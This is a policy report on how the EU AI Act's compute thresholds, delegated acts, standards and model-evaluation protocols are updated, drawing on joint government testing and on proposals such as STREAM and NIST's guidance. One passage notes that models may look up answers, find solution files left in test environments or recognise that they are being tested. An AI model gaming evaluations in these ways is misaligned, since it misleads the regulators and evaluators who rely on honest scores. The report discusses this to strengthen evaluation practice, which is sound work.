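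The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, changing some of these procedures but leaving Articles 7, 51 and 52 unchanged. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. Instead, it assesses whether a code covers the providers' duties and publishes its conclusion. This should make revised codes quicker to bring in. Lawmakers said they made the change because codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

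Only harmonised standards and common specifications create a presumption of conformity with the Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets this presumption once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications. It must repeal them once an adequate harmonised standard is available.

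The Act also provides for warnings between reviews. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of experts, independent of AI providers, whose jobs include helping to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the relevant facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, national authorities can also ask the Commission to enforce the rules, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

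Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert from the panel or set a deadline for an answer. By contrast, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into an AI system that the Office supervises, the Digital Omnibus gives the Office four months to announce whether it will use its powers or explain why not. A similar deadline for the panel's alerts would make them harder to ignore.

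The panel is now at work, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026). Uuk also reported that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments at a meeting that month, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission is therefore collecting at least some of the evidence it would need to revise a threshold.

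The Act's scheduled reviews do little to update the rules on model evaluation. Under Article 112, the European Commission checks the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. This check leaves out the Annex XIII criteria and the compute threshold, which probably goes out of date faster than any other number or list in the Act. The AI Office must also develop an "objective and participative methodology" for judging risk levels, but it covers high-risk uses, banned practices and systems that need extra transparency, not models. The first general report on the whole Act is due by August 2029, five years after it entered into force.

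### One delegated act from start to finish

If the Commission wanted to raise the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, it would have to follow the rules in Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces as amended.

1. The AI Office gathers evidence. Recital 111 asks it to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts.
2. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time, and their own experts can attend the meetings. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
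3. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council together, let us say on 1 February 2027.
4. Parliament and the Council have until 1 May to object. Either can extend the period by three months, to 1 August. To block the act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their populations. Neither can rewrite it.
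5. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. This can happen before 1 May if both tell the Commission early that they have no objection.

The last stages therefore usually take three to six months, in addition to the time spent drafting. Article 97 has no emergency procedure. Six months is tolerable for updating a compute threshold, but it would be a long time to replace a test whose questions had just leaked, since several new models could come out before the replacement became law.

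The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the term ends, around the start of November 2028. At the end of the term, the power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months beforehand. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force would remain valid.

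The yearly check under Article 112 runs only until the delegated powers end. If Parliament let them lapse in 2029, the Commission would lose its quick way of changing the list of high-risk uses and would no longer have to consider every year whether the list needed changing.

### No new threshold by December 2026

There is no sign that, by early December 2026, the Commission had adopted a delegated act on the thresholds or published a draft of one. Holistic AI's *Article 51*, which the company checked against the official text, describes that article of the Act as unchanged since its adoption.

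In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans to update the threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. Article 52 already allows this, but only in exceptional cases. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, which may explain why the Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged.

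Nine months later there was still no commitment to an update. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The threshold had not changed since the Act was passed when the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules began on 2 August 2026. Euronews called Brussels the world's top AI regulator in its article on the start of enforcement, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

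If 10<sup>25</sup> operations is enough to build a model that could cause severe harm, the EU has good reason to evaluate tens of such models, and the Commission may be right to keep the old threshold. But it could have explained its reasons and given developers a date for the next review, though Article 51 doesn't require it to do either.

The legislative procedure was evidently not the slow part of updating the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had passed it into law by July 2026. It made 43 numbered sets of changes to the Act through ordinary legislation, the route that delegated acts are meant to avoid. One change banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This required legislation because the Commission cannot add to the list of banned practices by delegated act.

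The amendment probably passed in time because it faced a deadline. Without the amendment, most of the rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the new law entered into force. The decision on the compute threshold had no comparable deadline. The Omnibus does set a deadline for one of its new delegated powers, which will be a further test of whether deadlines help. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where sectoral product laws already give enough protection for some of the high-risk rules to be relaxed.

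### Late standards and postponed duties

The record on harmonised standards is worse. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have kept up to date, reports that the first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

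The first standard came nearly three and a half years after the request. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers gave the missing standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

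The postponement has lasting effects, because the high-risk rules do not generally apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring system launched before December 2027, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole". A company that lawfully sells a single copy of a system before the deadline can go on selling identical copies afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

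The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Omnibus changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks they only give the EU more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix. Even for those who support these requirements, the new dates will help only if the standards are ready before then, and the Omnibus sets no deadline for finishing the standards.

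The delay also covers Article 7, which sets out the procedure for updating the list of high-risk uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the procedure does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. By then, 40 of the 60 months in the Commission's first period of delegated power will have passed. Until Article 7 applies, the Commission can conclude in a yearly check that a use is missing from the list, but adding that use will apparently require new legislation.

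By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's researchers. It pointed companies to the Code of Practice instead. The Omnibus instructed the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk systems. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long as before, the first would appear in mid-2030.

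The Commission also cannot fall back on writing common specifications for models. Article 41 allows this only after the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have failed to provide a suitable one. The Commission has not requested a standard for models.

Lawmakers thus treated the two groups of companies differently. They gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply, partly because standards and other guidance were late. Providers of the most capable models have had a duty to use "standardised protocols" since August 2025, and have faced enforcement since August 2026, although no official standard for those protocols exists. This gap is easier to defend because there are few such providers, they employ many of the world's experts on testing, and the Code gives them something to follow. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard can also show the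 Commission that it complies by other adequate means. But without an agreed protocol, the Commission has to decide for itself whether an evaluation is good enough.

### Could the EU update tests in the same way?

A new annex to the Act could list approved tests for Article 55, with the Commission able to amend it as it can amend Annex III. Some of the procedure for amending Annex III would work well for this list.

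Most usefully, the Act separates the duty to evaluate models from the list of tests in the annex. If every test on the list became useless, providers would still have to evaluate their models, and the Commission could replace the tests without reopening the debate over whether evaluation should be compulsory. If the law's main text named the tests, Parliament would have to amend it every time one failed.

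Alerts would also work here, with a small extension. The scientific panel now sends alerts about models, and it could also send one when a test leaks or when every new model reaches the top score. Its job already includes helping with benchmarks, so its members would be well placed to notice either problem.

A scheduled review would help, but a yearly one suits a list of uses much better than a list of tests. Employers will almost certainly still be ranking job applicants by computer in ten years, so a list of uses that includes recruitment will still be correct. A test can become outdated within months, and might then be useless for most of a year before the next review.

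Article 7's conditions for removing a high-risk use would need the most rethinking if they were applied to tests. The first condition is that the use has become safe, but a test usually saturates because models have become more dangerous. If the Commission had to show that the risk had disappeared, it could never retire such a test. Letting it delete tests without any condition might remove the only check on a danger that had just become real. The other condition, that a deletion must not lower the overall level of protection, works better. It would allow the Commission to retire a test only if another test or a standing precaution covered the same danger.

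The conditions for adding an entry would cause a different problem if they were applied to tests. A new high-risk use must belong to an existing area, and only Parliament and the Council can create a new area. The Commission has to report on the need for new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that. Under the same restriction, the Commission could add a tenth biology test within months but might wait years for permission to test for an unfamiliar danger. Article 7 also treats past harm as one sign of risk, but nobody wants to wait for that evidence in the case of biological weapons.

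The Digital Omnibus contains a better template in the new Annex XIV, a list of types of AI that assessment bodies use to specify which types they are qualified to check. The Commission can add, withdraw or move entries on the same grounds, namely "technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence". The list also has an entry for emerging technologies that no other entry covers, including AI agents. A list of tests could include both features. An open entry for new dangers would require providers to look for them before the Commission had approved a test.

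A further obstacle to putting test questions in an annex is that the EU publishes its laws, including their annexes. Publication helps a rule such as the one that lists recruitment as a high-risk use. But if the Commission published 200 virology questions in the Official Journal, they would soon turn up in training data. The annex could therefore describe what a test must measure, how testers should run it and who keeps the questions, but it could not contain the questions. Somebody outside the normal lawmaking process would have to write and replace them.

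### Who should decide

Expertise is as strong a reason as speed for giving the Commission these powers. Members of Parliament can decide that a model able to help build a weapon needs scrutiny, but they have no particular skill in choosing between thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and even less in judging whether a benchmark is saturated. Delegated acts let them leave such questions to specialists and still keep a veto. This works only if the specialists are there to do the job. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but these are subject to the normal budget procedure and so are not guaranteed.

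The objection is that setting a technical number can also decide a political question. EU treaties allow delegation only for non-essential parts of a law. Raising the compute threshold tenfold would be a significant change, because it could free many companies from the duty to evaluate their models. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for economic reasons. Parliament could reject such a change but could not propose a smaller one. Tests would raise the same problem. Virologists can choose the questions, but if the Commission could change the pass mark by delegated act, it would also be deciding how much help to a would-be attacker society will tolerate.

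Supporters can answer that the legislature keeps more control than this suggests. It wrote the definition of high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can't change by delegated act, and it can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. That seems a fair answer if the Commission does too much, but a weaker one if it does nothing, because Parliament and the Council then have no act to veto.

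Inaction also reduces legal certainty. Consider a European company that decided in the summer of 2025 to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It knew that the Commission was thinking about the threshold and that two large governments wanted it higher. If the threshold rose before the release, the company might not need to evaluate the model for systemic risk. If it stayed the same, the company would need testers, documents and a notification. More than a year later, the threshold had not changed and the company still had no date for a decision. A change with six months' notice would have been easier to plan for.

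Courts can sometimes force the Commission to act. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by the legal deadline of 13 December 2013. Article 51(3) of the AI Act sets no such deadline, so a claimant would first have to prove that a new threshold had become "necessary".

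## What would make an evaluation a standard: the proposals of 2024 to 2026

Article 55 requires developers to use "standardised protocols", but no official body has written any. Researchers and government institutes have tried to work out what these protocols should contain. In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed four requirements for any evaluation that a regulator relies on: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

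### The four requirements

An evaluation has internal validity if its result accurately describes the model under the test conditions and does not come from a flaw in the method. The science benchmark whose results varied across ten runs fails this requirement. Paskov and colleagues also warn that a test with too little statistical power can miss a real ability or exaggerate a small one. They suggest that standards specify sample sizes and statistical tests, and require evidence that the test questions were not in the training data.

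Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a newer one answers 68. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

or about seven percentage points. The gap of eight points could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions the standard error would be about two points, and the same gap would be convincing. NIST has since published a statistical method for measuring this kind of uncertainty, which it demonstrated on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. Thresholds raise the same problem. Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold on one of Anthropic's planning tasks by only 0.01, a margin that means little unless we know how much the score varies between runs.

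External validity is the extent to which a result predicts what the model will do outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. Meta tested whether it complied with harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, so a serious attacker would not use the version Meta tested. To avoid this, testers should define the risk precisely, design the tasks with specialists, and use strong elicitation, including fine-tuning. Red teams should also disclose how they chose their experts and how long those experts had access to the model.

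An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. As of 2024, the field had paid little attention to reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues want testers to document their hardware, software and elicitation methods, and to release their data and code securely to prevent contamination. Because some evaluations are hard to repeat exactly, testers could skip this requirement if they carefully justified it.

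An evaluation is portable if another institution can run it on its own computers without rebuilding it. This matters in the EU, where the AI Act allows for several kinds of tester. Few common tools existed in 2024, although the UK's AI Safety Institute had released Inspect, a program for running and scoring evaluations. Paskov and colleagues want software that works with any model and lets testers swap in one another's prompts and tools.

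The EU's Code of Practice now requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The guide does not list portability among the Code's requirements.

The requirements can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes scores easier to compare, but a prompt that works well for one model may bring out little of what another can do. The NAAIMES guide recommends scoring all answers the same way but letting the prompts vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. That is usually the aim when testing for dangerous abilities, so a standard that fixed the wording of every prompt would understate some models' abilities.

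### When governments ran the same test

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which later became NAAIMES, reported the results. The network knew that some of the benchmarks were probably saturated, but it wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model.

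| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K), % | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), % | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five points. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and differences in how their software extracted the final answer. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

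The US team's score on the reading test was almost ten points above the UK's because the US team had spent more time improving its prompts, not because of errors. If a law had set a threshold of 80 per cent, the model would have exceeded it in the US test and fallen short in the UK and Singapore tests. The institutes reported the range of scores and documented their choices. That works well for researchers, but a regulator with a single threshold needs to know how much effort testers should put into elicitation.

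These results are discouraging because the conditions were so favourable. Government specialists met every week, used a model that anyone can download, and asked questions with known answers. Evaluations of dangerous abilities often lack at least one of these advantages.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later exercise, which tested agents and had nine participants, including the European Commission. One part used about 1,500 tasks and nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked the judgements. The two models disagreed with the reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. In most languages the models were more lenient, so a regulator who relied on them would have thought the agents safer than the reviewers did.

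In the cybersecurity part, testers changed one setting at a time on two open models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. The models also ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the bugs may have made them look less capable. This part covered only two models and had limited statistical power, so its figures will not apply to every test, but they show that testers using the same benchmark can get different results.

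### Rules for running a benchmark

Testers can prevent many of these differences by following the same working practices. NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to fit the purpose, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and meant for developers, outside evaluators and companies that use AI.

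The NAAIMES guide builds on NIST's draft and adds detail for outside evaluators. One of its most useful rules is to test prompts on questions that were not used to tune them, because the score on the tuning questions will be too high. The guide calls reporting that score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends trying out ideas on two to five questions, tuning the prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the benchmark, and keeping the rest for the final test.

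This has a cost. A benchmark of 200 questions might leave only 50 for the final test. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or seven points, twice the figure for all 200 questions. The guide accepts that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. A regulator who wanted both strong elicitation and a precise score would have to commission larger benchmarks.

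Testers should also keep complete logs and record the exact version of the model, the company hosting it and all the settings. The three institutes needed these details to explain their maths scores. The guide recommends numbering each version of a test, as programmers do with software. Fixing a bug might turn version 1.0.0 into 1.0.1, while a major redesign would produce version 2.0.0. A regulator could then update a test regularly and still know which scores it could safely compare.

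Other rules deal with misleading scores. A model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment, so testers should disable internet access unless the task needs it and read the transcripts. They should also report any signs that the model recognised the test. The guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, which may reveal a badly configured copy of the model. This check is sensible, but an outside evaluator who keeps adjusting a test until its score matches the developer's is no longer providing an independent result.

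Written guidance cannot keep test questions secret, so NIST is launching a separate programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. The first three tasks are in image analysis, so the programme will not yet help measure dangerous abilities. The same arrangement could work for virology questions if developers trusted the government with their models and the government was willing to look after the questions.

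### What developers leave out of their reports

Outsiders can only check an evaluation if they know how the developer ran it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Subject | Number of criteria | Examples of what the report should state |
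|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, with a sample question |
| Test design and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answers, and how far the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools used |
| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, and the number of runs |
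| Comparison | 5 | The qualifications of the human experts, their scores, and the time they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Not every criterion applies to every test, since some depend on whether people or software graded the answers. A report earns half a point on a criterion for giving the minimum information and a full point for giving all the information. Developers may leave out dangerous or secret details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

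Several criteria would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had told anyone this beforehand. In one of their invented examples, a company registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score of 60 or more would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to further tests. If the model then scored 65, the company could not raise the threshold without admitting the change.

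McCaslin and colleagues also prefer comparisons with human experts to comparisons with other models. A less advanced developer may show that its model scores below a leading one, but they warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which developers keep comparing their models with ever more capable ones and each model can look acceptable while the absolute danger grows. This is also a good reason to be wary of any threshold set by the score of an existing "reference model".

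*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None of the three gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or clear conditions that would have disproved its conclusions.

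The standard measures what reports omit, not how good the testing was, but in the case of o3 an omission hid a real improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and its report mentioned this format without explaining what difference it might make. When the test's designers later used their recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

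Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favours the model, because the experts took the harder version. Even so, the original report showed that Gemini had improved but not that it performed at about expert level.

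All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they admit that the scoring involved some judgement. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people assess most of the tests independently and invited the companies to object to the results. Most of the omissions would be easy to fix, because a developer can describe a test's format or the human experts in a few sentences.

McCaslin and colleagues say that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet their standard, as long as it gives readers the information they need to notice the flaws. A perfect score therefore would not show that a model is safe, or even that the test was good. A regulator would still need someone to read the report, and the power to demand a better test.

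### How much testing can a regulator demand?

A regulator could satisfy nearly every scientific requirement by demanding larger samples, stronger elicitation and more experts, but the cost would keep rising. EU law limits such demands through the principle of proportionality. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain how the principle might apply to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Several of them work at the AI Office, but the paper does not commit the Office to anything, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

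One of the principle's three steps is that an evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether it is realistic, relates closely to the specific risk, follows sound measurement practice and detects meaningful changes in performance. A saturated benchmark may therefore be unsuitable.

An evaluation must also be necessary, so a regulator may not demand it if a less burdensome one would be at least as effective. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. To judge this, the regulator considers how dangerous the model seems, how large the company is, and whether the company caused its own difficulties. A developer that announced a release date before starting its tests would therefore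 have a weak case for skipping them for lack of time.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the steps with the risk that an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of the three tests they consider. It gives the model sections of code into which researchers have inserted flaws, so the model has much less code to search. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive. It contains many more flaws, of more varied kinds, and requires the model to find and exploit them under realistic conditions.

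CyberGym and HonestCyberEval are both suitable in this example, because each provides information about the specific danger. Both are also necessary for the level of information they provide. No cheaper test among the three provides as much information as CyberGym, and HonestCyberEval costs less for a regulator who only wants a quick check.

A model that clearly fails the easy test is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the regulator can stop there. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, because real attackers do not get such helpful hints. The regulator could then require CyberGym, or first require BountyBench, a test of intermediate difficulty.

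We can work out when this approach saves money. If the cheap test costs $c$, the expensive one costs $C$, and a share $p$ of models pass the cheap test, the average cost per model is

$$c + pC$$

compared with $C$ if every model takes the expensive test. Screening is cheaper only when $c < (1-p)C$. If the cheap test costs €10,000, the expensive one costs €200,000 and half of the models pass, the average falls to €110,000. Once all the leading models pass, it rises to €210,000, and the cheap test is a waste of €10,000. Screening is also safe only if a model that fails the easy task would fail the hard one as well, so even the cheap test needs proper elicitation.

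The framework gives regulators sensible questions to ask, but little help in answering them. In the example, all three tests are suitable and necessary, so the first two steps eliminate nothing. Mougan and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to compare the information from different evaluations, and that the final choice requires a value judgement. But they say the precautionary principle, which is also binding in EU law, gives considerable weight to continuing to evaluate until the regulator is confident about the risk. Without that principle, a company could use proportionality to argue against almost any expensive test.

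### A taskforce to maintain the standard

Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep all these rules up to date. It could belong to the AI Act's scientific panel or to the advisory forum, which gives the Commission technical advice. Unlike the panel, the forum would allow industry experts to join, and one of its permanent members is the standards body CEN, which has links to international standard-setters.

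The taskforce would help maintain a list of systemic risks and describe experiments that could show whether each is present. It would publish updated standards regularly, for example every twelve months or whenever the panel sent a qualified alert.

The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators, check from time to time that they were still fit for the job, and audit evaluations by developers, the AI Office and others. This is a lot of power for one small group. If a bad standard led to a bad evaluation, the taskforce would have to find fault with its own standard. The EU could reduce this problem by giving the audits to different people.

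Developers would have to give the taskforce documents including benchmark scores, the model's answers, the elicitation methods, and the number of days and working hours spent on the evaluation. They would also have to provide a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune it, and information about its training data. In some cases the taskforce would need "white-box" access, which lets researchers examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

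Companies have good reason to worry about their trade secrets, and a leaked model without safeguards would also be dangerous. Paskov and colleagues suggest that researchers could work in secure rooms at the company or use a restricted connection that never gives them the model itself. They cite the EU's 2022 code on disinformation as a precedent, under which Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to help fund an independent body to vet researchers who want access to their data.

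Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce could fail. It might be unable to match industry salaries, or hire so slowly that good candidates go elsewhere. Conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus could prevent it from keeping up with AI. They suggest letting it design its own procedures and offer adequate pay, although both would require unusual flexibility from EU institutions.

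The taskforce could also do harm. Extra paperwork might discourage new evaluators when there are already too few. Politicians might see a published standard, conclude that the risk is under control, and neglect other precautions. This second danger would be hard to detect because, as the researchers acknowledge, it is hard to tell whether such standards work. They therefore recommend considering other measures, such as shared testing facilities and rewards for people who discover new risks.

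### Could a standard freeze immature methods?

Critics of standardising early can argue that nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate these models, so making today's methods compulsory would slow the search for better ones. Developers would put their effort into the legally required tests, and an evaluator with a better idea would have to run the official test anyway. NIST took this concern seriously in 2025, when it circulated an outline for a standard on AI testing and asked reviewers to point out any content that was "not ready for standardization".

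Testing has already changed a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A detailed standard from that period would have specified how to ask a question and mark the answer, but it would have included little guidance on testing an agent that works for hours with a web browser and a terminal.

A standard can fix the procedure for an evaluation and leave the test content open. Whether a test is about viruses or banking software, the developer can publish its uncertainty, keep its logs and state in advance which results would change its conclusion. If every virology question in use today leaked tomorrow, nearly all of STREAM's criteria would still apply to the replacements. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it.

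Procedures can become outdated too, though more slowly. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and warns that following it is not enough for red-teaming or uplift studies. Procedure is also hard to separate from content. For example, three government institutes got different scores on school maths partly because of a technical detail, the limit on how much text a model may produce.

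The joint tests suggest how to write such rules so that they last longer. In the cybersecurity exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, which are words or parts of words, produced almost no additional successes. UK AISI advises testers to find the point where a comparable model stops benefiting from more tokens, and to set the limit beyond it. A more capable model may make good use of 50 million tokens. Testers following this advice would then raise the limit themselves, whereas a standard that fixed it at 2.5 million would have to be amended.

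## A capability score revised every six months, 2025

The EU decides which models must be tested mainly by training compute, but the AI Act also mentions "indicators and benchmarks". *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how benchmarks could be used for this decision. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score, compares that score with a chosen model's, and recommends revising the whole method every six months.

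Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The Centre published six studies by these experts in October 2025. The studies are not Commission policy, and the European Commission's July 2026 text of Article 51 still did not mention a capability score. Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only that their method identifies models with high-impact capabilities. They leave open whether it is suitable for deciding which models legally present systemic risk.

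### Choosing the benchmarks

To qualify, a benchmark should measure general abilities or add a skill that the others do not cover. It should be widely accepted (more than 100 citations would be a simple sign of this) and open to the public. It should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. If a good benchmark is too expensive, the regulator can use a subset of its tasks.

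A benchmark must also not be saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its ceiling, which normally means 99 per cent or more. The regulator may lower the ceiling if some of the official answers are wrong. Without this discretion, a test with wrong answers to 3 per cent of its questions might never count as saturated, even though it would stop separating good models at about 97 per cent. In the researchers' trial, the top three models scored 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 per cent on a programming test called HumanEval. The rule would have kept this test, although the researchers thought it might no longer separate the best models.

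The suggested set has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, each with ten options. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 contains the hardest of five levels of maths problems. The fourth is HumanEval. The other two test agents, one with 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and the other with a light version of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. The trial used only the first four.

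Companies can check their own models against public benchmarks, but public questions end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator could also keep hidden questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones was probably trained on the answers.

### From four results to one score

The trial's scores form a table with a row for each of the 33 models and a column for each of the four benchmarks. The benchmark scores tend to be correlated, so a model that is good at science is usually good at maths. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the difference between the models. The researchers interpret this sum as general capability.

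For each benchmark $i$, they take the model's result $x_i$, subtract the average result $m_i$, and divide by $s_i$, which measures how widely the models' results vary. They then multiply by $p_i$, the weight from the PCA, and add everything up:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i p_i \, \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

A model with exactly average results therefore scores zero. With the trial's numbers filled in, the formula becomes

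$$\text{Score} = 2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

where each result is a number between 0 and 1. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' results on it varied least. After adjusting for such differences, all four benchmarks count almost equally.

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. They stress that this choice is arbitrary and that the actual choice would depend on law, policy and risk.

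Take an invented model with results of 0.75, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, in the order of the formula. Its score is

$$1.95 + 1.80 + 1.61 + 1.78 - 5.25 = 1.89$$

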